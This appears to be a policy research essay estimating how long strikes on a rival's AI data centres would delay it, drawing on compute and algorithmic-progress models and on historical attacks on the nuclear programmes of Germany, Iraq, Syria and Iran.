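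Destroying compute does not permanently stop a determined country in any of these runs. The modeller calls this delay rather than denial, and the result supports a doubt raised in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* about whether sabotage could deny a rival progress. But a three-year delay could easily decide a race, since benchmarks suggest an American lead of about seven months.

### Would anyone keep building?

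The most doubtful assumption in the model is that investment continues as planned after an attack. The modeller admits that private investors and insurers would probably be scared off, and says the results apply to a government that keeps racing despite the sabotage and pays whatever that costs.

If funding for new data centres ran out, the delay would be longer than the model suggests. As a rough guide to how much longer, halving the flow of new chips in the worked example raised the lag after a year from four months to 11. During the war in the Gulf, insurance prices rose sharply after a few drone strikes. In the United States, where private companies pay for nearly all of the construction, a similar scare could cancel many projects unless the government took them over, which would be expensive even for the federal government at about $44 billion per gigawatt.

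But an attack might well lead the government that lost its data centres to spend more on AI than it had planned, because governments spend far more freely in wartime. This seems more likely in China, where the state already directs much of the investment and chips are in shorter supply than money. The assumption about investment may therefore be fairly safe for China, but it is unclear whether there would be enough chips to buy.

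The model includes the destruction of chips but leaves out the power supply, the buildings and the staff's willingness to stay, so its estimated delays are too short. Public data on China's compute is sparse, so the 14% share is partly a guess.

The third concerns efficiency. The model assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) and found that it was wrong for the most important improvement of the past decade, the switch to the transformer. The transformer, which almost all current language models use, had an advantage over the older design that grew with the size of the training run. They concluded that small models had benefited far less from algorithmic progress than people had thought. If that is right, a country that a strike had limited to small training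 runs would lose part of its efficiency as well as its chips, and multiplying the two factors as if they were independent would underestimate its recovery time.

### New algorithms come from experiments

The discussion so far has assumed that algorithmic efficiency grows at the same rate however many chips a strike destroys. People who favour strikes have good reason to object to this. Researchers need compute to test ideas for better algorithms, so a strike would also slow the efficiency growth that is supposed to help the struck country recover.

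Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, sets out the relationship using a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Labour here means research work, whether done by people or AI systems, and R&D compute is the computing power used to run their experiments. Each is less useful without the other, because researchers supply the ideas and need chips to find out which ones work.

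By this formula, if a 90% strike cuts R&D compute to a tenth but kills no researchers, progress slows to about 35% of its old pace (0.1^0.45). With no new chips, recovery through better algorithms then takes nearly six years instead of 2.1.

A strike would also reduce research labour, slowing progress further, because AI systems now do part of the research and run on chips. If AI had been doing half of the work, a 90% strike would cut total labour by 45%, and progress would fall to about 26% of its old pace. If AI had been doing all of it, computing power and labour would both fall to a tenth of their old levels, and so would progress. The country could recover some of the lost AI labour over time, since each gain in efficiency would let the remaining chips run more AI researchers. It could also rent AI labour from abroad if anyone were willing to supply it.

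Nobody has measured those exponents precisely, and a rule that holds for small changes in compute may fail for a tenfold cut. But a separate calculation with a modified version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model gave a similar answer. It compared a developer whose R&D compute stayed constant with one whose R&D compute fell to a tenth and stayed there. The second took about six times as long to move from one level of capability to the next, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times.

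### How closely research depends on compute

The evidence that algorithmic progress needs compute is decent, but none of it comes from a developer that suddenly lost its chips.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. Both time horizons and compute have been growing at steady rates. If new algorithms come from compute used for experiments, halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of time horizons. On the same assumption, a country whose compute stopped growing would eventually stop making progress, however good its researchers were.

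But the paper assumes this dependence and acknowledges that others may dispute it. The assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems keep improving their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. If such a singularity is possible, a country that still had enough chips to start one after a strike might not need any more.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used about a decade of data on staff and research compute at four leading developers to examine whether more of one could make up for less of the other. One analysis suggested that researchers could replace compute quite easily. Another, which allowed for the rising amount of compute needed for experiments at the frontier, suggested that they could hardly replace it at all. Four companies are too few to decide between the two results. The second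 analysis seems closer to the situation after a strike, though, because a country trying to reach the frontier needs to know which ideas work in very large models.

There is better evidence that AI systems now do much of the research. A METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing Anthropic's performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team is confident that faster growth in training compute cannot account for the doubling of the company's pace. The team tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current speed-up.

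The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and 1.4 times when the team includes other companies' models. Most of the tasks had clear answers, unlike much real research. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Tadepalli thinks 80% is too high. Researchers who work faster have more ideas to test, so Anthropic would have had strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. Counting that extra compute separately brings AI's own share of the acceleration below half, and the compute explains much of the rest.

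This argument hardly matters for deciding whether to strike, because AI assistants and experiments run in data centres and a strike would take away both.

It matters how soon AI takes over the rest of the work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI development. They define it as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire its human ones than employ the world's best researchers without AI. From then on, a country's number of researchers would depend mostly on its chips. Parrack (2026) draws the same conclusion for peacetime in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* He estimates the American advantage in compute at nine to one and expects it to turn increasingly into an advantage in research speed and manpower. A strike that destroyed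 90% of China's compute, with no American losses, would raise the ratio to 90 to one.

This weakens the knowledge-diffusion argument more than any estimate of building time does. The argument was strongest when people did all of the research, because they mostly work outside the data centre.

The dependence is not complete, however. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that some advances don't need large clusters, so sabotage would do little to stop them. The method behind DeepSeek's R1 was one such advance, as the $30 reproduction at Berkeley showed. A struck country could also adopt improvements that foreign developers had found with their own chips and published. Because it would keep most of its ability to copy discoveries while losing much of its ability to make them, it could follow the leaders at a distance but probably not overtake them.

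### Six weeks without a training run

A delay at Anthropic is close to a small peacetime comparison. At the end of November, Amodei (2026), who runs the company, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

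Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, delaying a training run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Even so, researchers make up more than 90% of the six weeks, because they keep their chips and go on finding improvements that they can use when the run starts.

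A strike that interrupted a single training run would cause little delay if the developer could continue its experiments elsewhere. To cause a long delay, an attacker would have to destroy the compute used for research, which is more scattered and does not need to be in one place.

Lasting restrictions have much more effect. In the same essay, Amodei proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model in their own research, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Each delay is at least twice as long as the wait because the rule slows every new generation of models, whereas Anthropic's pause happens once.

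Limiting research compute has a still larger effect. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that capping research on new capabilities at 15% of developers' compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for such research, so it would lose about three-quarters of its research compute while the cap was in force. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, add that a cap slows research immediately, as a strike would.

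The comparison suggests that a single strike on data centres would delay a rival by well under a year if new chips kept arriving. In the worked example, a country that loses 90% of its compute is back to almost half of its planned level after six months, whereas the cap stays in force throughout. To match the cap's effect, an attacker would have to keep the rival's chips scarce, either by cutting off the supply or by bombing again.

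These figures are not independent, so together they should carry less weight than the same number of separate estimates would. The strike model, the sixfold slowdown, the waiting periods, the six-week pause and probably the cap all rely on the AI Futures Project's assumptions about how compute and research turn into progress. If the group has overestimated how quickly AI will speed up its own development, all these figures will be wrong. Progress would then be slower both with and without a strike, and the struck country would have to wait longer for better algorithms to make up for its lost chips.

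## What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved before 2025

Those estimates come from models, because no state has yet bombed another's AI research to slow it down. But states have attacked one another's nuclear programmes since 1942, and political scientists still argue about whether the attacks worked. On the whole they find that bombing sometimes delayed a programme, but by less than the attackers claimed. Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, the most famous case, may have brought an Iraqi bomb closer.

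### Why nobody can measure the delay

The delay that an attack causes is easy to define:

delay = date the country gets a bomb after the attack − date it would have got one without the attack

To measure how long an attack delayed a nuclear programme, historians have to compare the date the country built a bomb with the date it would have built one without the attack. The second date can only be estimated. In most of the nuclear cases there is no first date either, because Germany, Iraq and Syria never built a bomb. Both dates are therefore hypothetical in a claim such as "the raid delayed Iraq by ten years". Germany lost a war, Iraq provoked one by invading Kuwait, and Syria collapsed into civil war.

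Iraq had no nuclear weapon in 1991, ten years after Israel destroyed its reactor. Jeremy Tamsett, in one of the most careful defences of the raid, takes this as proof that it worked. The political scientist Dan Reiter replies in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) that Iraq would have had no bomb by 1991 even without the raid.

It would help to compare programmes that someone attacked with programmes that everyone left alone, but attackers don't choose their targets at random.

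### When states attack

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to do either when the two countries had fought before, when the target had a highly autocratic government, or when their foreign policies were far apart. The prospect of retaliation did not deter states, and worries about international condemnation seemed to make no difference.

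That last finding is surprising, and it may partly reflect what they counted. A government that plans a strike and then drops the plan for fear of war still counts as having "seriously considered" one. Many known cases are like this. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes how President Kennedy weighed attacks on China's programme before its first test in 1964, India planned to destroy a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s, and the United States prepared for a strike on North Korea in 1994. None of these attacks went ahead. American officials thought the military consequences would be too severe in China and North Korea, and Indian officials feared international condemnation. So fear of the consequences may do little to stop governments from considering a strike, but more to stop them from carrying it out.

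These choices distort any comparison of attacked and unattacked programmes, in both directions. A dictator who has recently fought a war probably wants a bomb badly and will persist after an attack, which makes attacks look less effective than they would be against a less determined government. But Fuhrmann also points out that Iraq and Syria each had a single facility on which everything else depended when Israel struck them. If attackers pick easy targets, attacks will look more effective than they would be in general. There is no obvious way to tell which bias is larger.

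### Sixteen attacks

A year later, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) asked whether attacks work, examining 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 in *Attacking the Atom*. They counted any use of force by a state against facilities related to a nuclear weapons programme, provided the attacker meant to delay the bomb. They separated peacetime attacks from attacks during a war already under way.

They concluded that the peacetime attacks delayed the nuclear programmes, but only modestly. The wartime attacks achieved less, because pilots and commandos often failed to hit their targets or did not know where the important sites were.

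The 16 attacks amount to fewer than 16 independent cases, because several were repeated raids on the same plant and all of them targeted the programmes of four countries: Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. The difference in results between peacetime and wartime attacks may also have little to do with whether the countries were at war. Israel's two peacetime raids each hit one large building whose location everyone involved knew, whereas the Americans in 1991 were trying to destroy a programme that Iraq had hidden and spread over many sites. A hidden programme would presumably have been just as hard to destroy in peacetime.

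Kreps and Fuhrmann also noticed that the attacks that delayed a programme came well before the target was close to a bomb, which is when an attack is hardest to justify under international law. In forecasts for AI compute, too, the earliest attacks cause the longest delays and are the hardest to justify.

Their data end in 2007, and many operations since then have been covert. Horschig's replication data for *Turning a Blind Eye* extend the list of preventive attacks to 2023 and show that such attacks have become more common.

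### What Iraq had in 1981

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms in a reactor when uranium absorbs neutrons, and chemists then separate it from the used fuel. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the explosion, from 0.7% in natural uranium to about 90%. Before 1981, Iraq had made much progress only on the plutonium route.

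Iraq signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, which obliged it to forgo nuclear weapons and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Reiter dates Iraq's interest in a bomb to 1971 and attributes it to fear of Israel's arsenal. Iraq later asked France for a reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, but in 1975 it agreed to sell Iraq a 70-megawatt research reactor that was much less suited to making plutonium. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, nevertheless called the purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon that September.

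In April 1979, explosions at a French factory wrecked the cores for Iraq's Osirak reactor just before the manufacturer was due to ship them. According to *Air Strike at Osirak* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the damage delayed the project by six months, and many people blamed Israeli intelligence. Iranian jets hit the reactor site in September 1980, early in the Iran–Iraq War, but did little damage. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the main reactor, which had never operated, in less than two minutes. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian.

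Estimates of how soon the reactor could have supplied enough plutonium for a bomb differ widely. Even the most compact design takes about 5 kilograms, and Iraq might not have been able to build one that small. The CIA thought the reactor could produce about 1 kilogram a year, Iraq's scientists 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. At those rates, Iraq would have needed between eight months and five years to collect 5 kilograms. The US Congressional Research Service thought 10 to 30 years more likely. Tamsett assumed the reactor could produce 25 kilograms a year, more than three times the Israeli figure.

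Those estimates all assume that nobody would have noticed Iraq making plutonium, but Reiter argues convincingly that somebody would have. To make enough for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods, each weighing up to 20 kilograms, in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. French technicians worked at the site continuously and filed daily reports. Making the plutonium would also have used far more fuel than research did, and France, which supplied the fuel, could have stopped sending it. USC Dornsife adds that the French government had pledged to shut the reactor down if Iraq tried to use it for weapons.

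Critics of the inspections, including the former IAEA official Roger Richter, answered that Iraq could have worked between visits or shut the inspectors out. Iraq did shut them out for a few months in 1980, saying that the Iranian raid had made the building unsafe. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed throughout those months and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. The safeguards seem to have been strong while France was involved. But Iraq had agreed to admit French technicians only until 1989, and Reiter says little about what might have happened afterwards.

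*Revisiting Osirak*, by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011), is the most thorough study of the Iraqi side and uses Iraqi sources unavailable to earlier writers. She concludes that Iraq had no dedicated nuclear weapons programme before the raid, and describes its efforts up to then as "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted by USC Dornsife). In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief published by International Security the same year, she explains that Iraq wanted to gain know-how at Osirak in case it later acquired a better reactor that inspectors could not visit, and did not intend to make plutonium for bombs there. If so, the reactor's main military value was the tacit skill that Iraqi scientists would have learned by running it.

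Reiter, by contrast, reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in defiance of the treaty. His source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist whose reliability Reiter questions in a footnote. Braut-Hegghammer's account rests on more and better evidence, and American documents released in 2021 support it. According to Hathalyoum, a news site, the documents strongly suggest that the Europeans building the reactor had already contained Iraq's ambitions.

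### What Iraq did next

The bombing left Iraq with its scientists and its highly enriched uranium. France had shipped about 12 kilograms, enriched to 93%, in 1980, and Iraq still had it ten years later. Iraq also later planned to salvage pumps, heat exchangers and generators from the wrecked reactor for a secret one.

However, Iraq could not replace the main reactor. It wanted France to rebuild it, and Saudi Arabia agreed to help pay. France insisted on supplying a new low-enriched fuel that was useless for weapons, and in the end declined to rebuild the reactor. A CIA-led investigation after the 2003 invasion, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), found that losing the reactor forced Iraq to turn to secret uranium enrichment by the mid-1980s.

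Saddam had jailed Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, in 1979 on suspicion of helping the opposition. In September 1981 he brought Jafar back and told him that Iraq would need a deterrent against Israel. Braut-Hegghammer, in an article quoted by the New Statesman, wrote that Iraq set up a secret weapons programme that same month, with its own organisation and staff and ample funding. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. IAEA inspectors could then confirm that the reactor was a ruin, while the weapons work continued in buildings they never entered.

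Iraq tried several ways of enriching uranium. From 1982 until mid-1987, one team worked on gaseous diffusion, which separates isotopes by forcing uranium gas through very fine barriers. Another team used electromagnets. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, both teams worked at al-Tuwaitha, the complex Israel had bombed, which made the staff nervous. Iraq also began designing a secret plutonium reactor in 1985 but dropped it three years later, without getting beyond paper studies.

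Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, finds that this effort had made little progress by 1987, and describes infighting and missed deadlines. Saddam had forbidden his scientists to seek help abroad, which kept the programme secret but deprived them of equipment and experience they badly needed. After a reorganisation, Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil ignored the ban and bought equipment from Germany and elsewhere, and progress sped up.

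When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it had one working centrifuge (a fast-spinning cylinder that enriches uranium) and plans for a thousand more. Jafar thought they would be ready in 1993 or 1994. The invasion prompted a rushed attempt to make a single bomb from uranium already in the country, including the French fuel that had survived the raid. The Gulf War began before the scientists had solved several problems of enrichment and weapon design.

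### How big the secret programme was

Nearly every critic of the Osirak raid quotes the same figures. Reiter writes that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, repeated Reiter's figures in a passage that RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012) reproduces. If these figures are right, staff grew 17.5-fold and funding 25-fold.

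The evidence for these widely cited numbers is weak. Reiter cites Jafar's memoir and a CNN interview that Hamza gave in February 2003, but does not say which figure came from which. *Operation Opera*, an online encyclopaedia entry, quotes Hamza as saying in the interview that "we became 7,000 with a $10 billion investment". In that quotation, he does not say that all 7,000 were scientists or give a period for the $10 billion. The $400 million seems to have been what Iraq had already invested by the time of the raid, so comparing the two figures does not compare annual budgets.

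Hamza is also an unreliable source. After defecting, Kamil called him a "professional liar". David Albright, a former weapons inspector who had once written an article with Hamza, decided that he had started to exaggerate his experiences. Hamza has also given conflicting assessments of the raid. He has said that bombing the reactor was a mistake that freed Saddam from the treaty, but also that Iraq would have had a bomb by 1990 without the raid.

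Other figures don't settle the matter. The journalist Bob Woodward, quoted in +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi*, gives 5,000 people. Jafar, another Iraqi physicist, Imad Khadduri, and Braut-Hegghammer all agree that Saddam committed far more to the programme after June 1981 than before. It is safe to believe that, but the exact multiple is uncertain. A programme can also employ many more people without getting to a weapon much sooner, as the years up to 1987 show.

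### Did the raid buy time?

Israel has claimed that the raid set Iraq back by at least ten years, and Ehud Barak, a former prime minister, once said as many as 15. Tamsett makes the most careful version of the argument. He says that Israel, by destroying the reactor, forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which raised supply and engineering problems that it could not overcome in time. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the new route was harder and slower, but thinks Saddam's new determination mattered more, and that it took Iraq to the threshold of a bomb within a decade.

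Albright estimates that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995 if it had not gone to war. That is the estimate given that the raid took place, and sources disagree about what the date would have been without it.

| Assumption about Iraq without the raid | First bomb without the raid | Effect of the raid |
|---|---|---|
| It diverts plutonium unnoticed and solves every design problem quickly | Mid-1980s | About ten years' delay |
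| Hamza's estimate is right | 1990 | About five years' delay |
| Reiter is right that weapon design would have held it up anyway | Some years after 1991 | Little or no delay |
| Braut-Hegghammer is right that it had no weapons programme to delay | After 1995, or never | A bomb came closer |

The account in the first row holds only if nobody at the reactor noticed what was happening. Reiter has a good objection to the second, which assumes that a small team on a small budget would have solved by 1990 the same design problems that a much larger team had failed to solve by 1991. The last two fit the evidence better, and most scholars who have studied the Iraqi side closely now hold a view close to one of them.

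But the critics cannot observe what Iraq would have done without the raid either. When Israel struck, Iraq had been at war with Iran for nearly nine months, and Reiter says that the Iranian revolution had already sharpened Iraq's interest in a bomb. Saddam might have spent heavily on a secret programme during the 1980s anyway. His words to Jafar suggest that the raid was at least a large part of his reason for doing so, but they come from Jafar's own memoir, published more than twenty years later.

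The raid may have mattered even if the delay was short. Kenneth Pollack, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the raid slowed Iraq just enough that it had no bomb when the Gulf War broke out, and that the war and the inspections afterwards made sure it never got one. If Iraq was close to a bomb in 1991, a setback of two or three years would have been enough. Reiter's point about weapon design counts against this. Even if Pollack is right, the outcome was luck, because nobody in 1981 could have planned on Saddam invading Kuwait.

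### Heavy water in Norway

The earliest case is the Allies' attacks on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway. Germany's nuclear scientists wanted to build a reactor that used heavy water to slow down neutrons, and no other plant could supply it. British commandos failed to reach the plant in 1942. Norwegian saboteurs blew up its equipment in February 1943, but it was producing again within months. That November, Allied bombers dropped hundreds of bombs on it, which according to Fuhrmann set production back by a few months. When the Germans tried to ship the remaining heavy water home in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it.

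No single attack did lasting harm, but the Allies attacked again each time Germany recovered. Together, the attacks kept Germany short of heavy water, which it could get nowhere else. They probably had little effect on Germany's chances of building a bomb, however. Reiter (2006), in *Preventive War and Its Alternatives*, argues that scientific and other errors would have kept Germany from coming close to one during the war, with or without heavy water.

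### Iraq in 1991 and after

In the Gulf War, the United States and its allies tried to destroy what Iraq had built since Osirak, launching nearly 1,000 air and missile attacks on its nuclear, biological and chemical sites. Fuhrmann says that many of the bombs missed, while Reiter says that they generally hit their chosen targets. They agree that the bigger problem was that the planners did not know about many of the sites. The US General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, later found that the campaign had hit "only a tiny fraction of the nuclear targets". Reiter blames this directly on Saddam's decision to disperse the programme after 1981.

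But Iraq never restarted its nuclear programme after the 1991 Gulf War. Its defeat forced it to accept inspectors with far greater powers than before, who found and destroyed the hidden sites, and sanctions cut it off from suppliers. Reiter writes that Saddam ended the programme after the war, and the Americans who invaded in 2003 to eliminate it found that it no longer existed.

The two strikes in between are harder to assess. In January 1993 the United States fired cruise missiles at an enrichment plant that had survived the war largely intact. Fuhrmann thinks this significantly curtailed Iraq's work on electromagnetic enrichment, but Reiter says the programme was already dormant. In December 1998 American and British forces bombed Iraq again, and only one of their targets seems to have been related to nuclear weapons. If Reiter is right, both attacks hit a programme that had already stopped,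 so its inactivity afterwards is no evidence that they worked.

Knowledge survived all of this. The scientists stayed in Iraq, and one of them, Mahdi Obeidi, kept centrifuge drawings and parts buried in his Baghdad garden until 2003. For twelve years, the people who knew most about Iraq's centrifuges had the documents and the memory of building one, but did nothing with them. This is the clearest case on record of a programme that did not restart even though the know-how survived. Inspectors and sanctions prevented a restart, and they were there because Iraq had lost a war.

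### Syria in 2007

Syria is the case closest to the outcome that advocates of a strike hope for. In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the bombing would be easy, but he refused because he expected an attack on a sovereign country without warning to cause "severe blowback". Israel's strike caused very little blowback. Few governments criticised Israel, and Syria bulldozed the ruins to limit what inspectors could learn from them.

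Amos Yadlin, who flew in the Osirak raid and was head of Israeli military intelligence in 2007, says that neither Iraq nor Syria ever fully resumed its programme. This seems correct for Syria, where nobody has found evidence that the project resumed. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* rightly disputes it for Iraq, whose programme was larger after 1981 than it had ever been before. In INSS's *The Begin Doctrine*, Yadlin also warns that a raid can lead to sanctions or all-out war, and that waiting sometimes produces a less drastic solution.

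It is less clear how much the raid contributed. Civil war broke out in 2011, and the government soon lost control of much of the country, including the area around the site. It would almost certainly have had to abandon a half-built reactor then. But Syria was at peace from late 2007 to early 2011, and apparently did not try again in that time.

### Where the delays were long

How quickly a programme recovered seems to have depended on whether the country had people who could do the work, whether anyone abroad would sell it what it lacked, and whether it was free to try to rebuild.

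| Attack | Skill at home | Outside suppliers | Freedom to rebuild | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 1942–44 | Strong, in Germany | None for heavy water beyond the plant itself | Little, as the Allies kept returning | No working German reactor by 1945 |
| Osirak, 1981 | Modest | France withdrew, but German firms sold enrichment equipment | Yes, in secret | A larger programme on a harder route |
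| Iraq, 1991 | Considerable | Sanctions cut most of them off | None under inspection | Iraq gave up |
| Syria, 2007 | Apparently little | North Korea, now exposed | Some, until the civil war | No known attempt to rebuild |

Skill alone does not explain the results. Iraq's scientists knew far more in 1991 than in 1981, but its programme recovered far less because it could no longer hide its work, hire people and buy equipment as it had after 1981. Germany had some of the best physicists in the world but remained short of heavy water.

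Suppliers mattered most to countries with little nuclear expertise of their own. Syria depended on North Korea, and once Israel had exposed the project, it would have been very hard to repeat without being caught. Iran depended on foreign builders for its nuclear power plant at Bushehr, and the lack of a willing one probably delayed the plant more than bombing did. The German company building it stopped work after the 1979 revolution, Iraq bombed the site repeatedly from 1984, and West Germany would not finish it. The plant did not supply electricity until 2011, after Russia took over construction.

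An attacker can restrict a country's freedom to rebuild by continuing to bomb it, as the Allies did in Norway, or by imposing inspections and sanctions, as the victors did in Iraq. Both require a war or something close to one. A single raid with no follow-up, like the one on Osirak, leaves the target free to start again elsewhere, and the target then has a better idea of what to hide.

Braut-Hegghammer suggests, only as a plausible hypothesis, that the effect of an attack also depends on the stage a programme has reached. A country that has barely begun may decide that starting again is too expensive, especially if no one will sell it the parts. A country halfway to a bomb could go either way, since rebuilding costs more but the attack has given it a new reason to want a deterrent. A country that can already produce its own bomb material will need less time to rebuild and has more invested,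 so an attack may push it to build a bomb it had not yet decided on. She also warns that a strike may be counterproductive in the long run unless someone addresses the target's security concerns.

Syria fits the first part of her hypothesis, and Iraq in 1981 falls somewhere between the first and second parts. None of these attacks tested the last part, because no country had bombed a nuclear programme that had mastered enrichment until Israel and the United States attacked Iran's in 2025.

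## Iran in 2025 and 2026: a recent test of whether knowledge survives bombing

When Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme on 13 June 2025, Iran had been enriching uranium for almost twenty years and was building its own centrifuges. Its engineers could start rebuilding without learning anything new, which makes the case a good test of the knowledge-diffusion argument. Eighteen months later, there is no public evidence that Iran is enriching uranium again, and it is unclear whether it is unable to or has chosen not to.

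### What Iran had in June 2025

A 2015 agreement capped Iran's uranium enrichment at 3.67%, enough for power-station fuel, in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, and Iran later began enriching to 60%. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium at that level, enough for ten bombs if enriched further.

Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, and enrichment to 60% reduces that ratio to less than one to one. Iran had therefore done about 99% of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and a small fraction of its centrifuges could have done the rest.

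Before the June 2025 strikes, Iran was running three enrichment plants, two at Natanz and one inside a mountain at Fordow. It had nearly 22,000 centrifuges at its main sites, according to a count by the Institute for Science and International Security reported in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). On 12 June Iran told the IAEA about a fourth plant, at Isfahan.

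Iran had no known programme to turn its uranium into a weapon. American intelligence agencies and the IAEA say that Iran stopped work on a warhead in 2003, though Israel and some experts think it secretly continued parts of that work. No Iranian nuclear attack was imminent, so as far as the nuclear programme is concerned, Israel's attack was preventive, though Israel called it pre-emptive. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* argues that the choice of targets also suggests this, since Natanz was the only nuclear site Israel hit in its first round.

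### What the bombs destroyed and what they missed

Israel bombed Iran for 12 days. The United States joined in on 22 June, striking Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Post Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes* concludes that the attacks "effectively destroyed Iran's centrifuge enrichment program". Iran also lost much of its ability to make new centrifuges, produce the uranium gas they spin, and turn enriched uranium into the metal for a bomb's core. But it probably still had some centrifuges that it had built and not yet installed.

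The IAEA believes that about half of Iran's 60% enriched uranium was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. The strikes hit the entrance, but diplomats said the complex itself seemed largely unharmed, according to The Jerusalem Post. Iran has not said what happened to the uranium, and no inspector has seen it since the strikes.

Iran lost most of its centrifuges but apparently kept most of its enriched uranium. It also kept nearly all the people who knew how to use both, although Israel killed some of the most senior.

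### Months or years

The first estimates of the setback came out within days and differed widely. Trump said the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's enrichment facilities. An American official told NPR (2025) that an early intelligence assessment had found only "limited" damage to critical infrastructure at Fordow. Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* recounts that this assessment, by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, put the setback at "maybe a few months". Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, and John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, both said Iran would need years to rebuild.

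The Pentagon soon estimated the setback at up to two years, longer than its own agency had, according to Middle East Eye's *US intel says war on Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear*. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* cites two arms-control specialists outside government, James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis, who thought Iran had suffered serious losses but could still build a weapon within a year.

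| Who estimated, and when | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency, June 2025 | A few months | Setback to the programme |
| Gabbard and Ratcliffe, June 2025 | Years | Rebuilding the main plants |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission, June 2025 | Many years | Setback to Iran's ability to develop a weapon |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, June 2025 | Months | Getting some centrifuges running again |
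| Pentagon, July 2025 | One to two years | Setback to the programme |
| Acton and Lewis, 2025 | Up to a year | Building one weapon with what was left |
| American intelligence agencies, summer 2025 and again in May 2026 | 9 to 12 months, up from 3 to 6 | Building one weapon |

The last column accounts for much of the disagreement. Gabbard and Grossi could both be right, because a country could need years to rebuild three large plants but less than one year to make a single bomb from uranium it already has.

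The estimates also rest on different evidence. The Defense Intelligence Agency wrote its report within days, before anyone could have examined the underground halls, and marked it "low confidence". David Petraeus, a former director of the CIA, warned against reading too much into it, according to CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*. The Israeli commission said the achievement could last indefinitely if Iran did not get access to nuclear material, a condition that most headlines left out and that nobody has been able to check. The governments that ordered the strikes also had an obvious interest in high estimates.

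The last row of the table is probably the most useful, because it gives figures from both before and after the strikes. The Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* attributes both figures to people familiar with the assessments. If the figures are right, the strikes added between three and nine months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb. That is close to the leaked estimate that the White House rejected.

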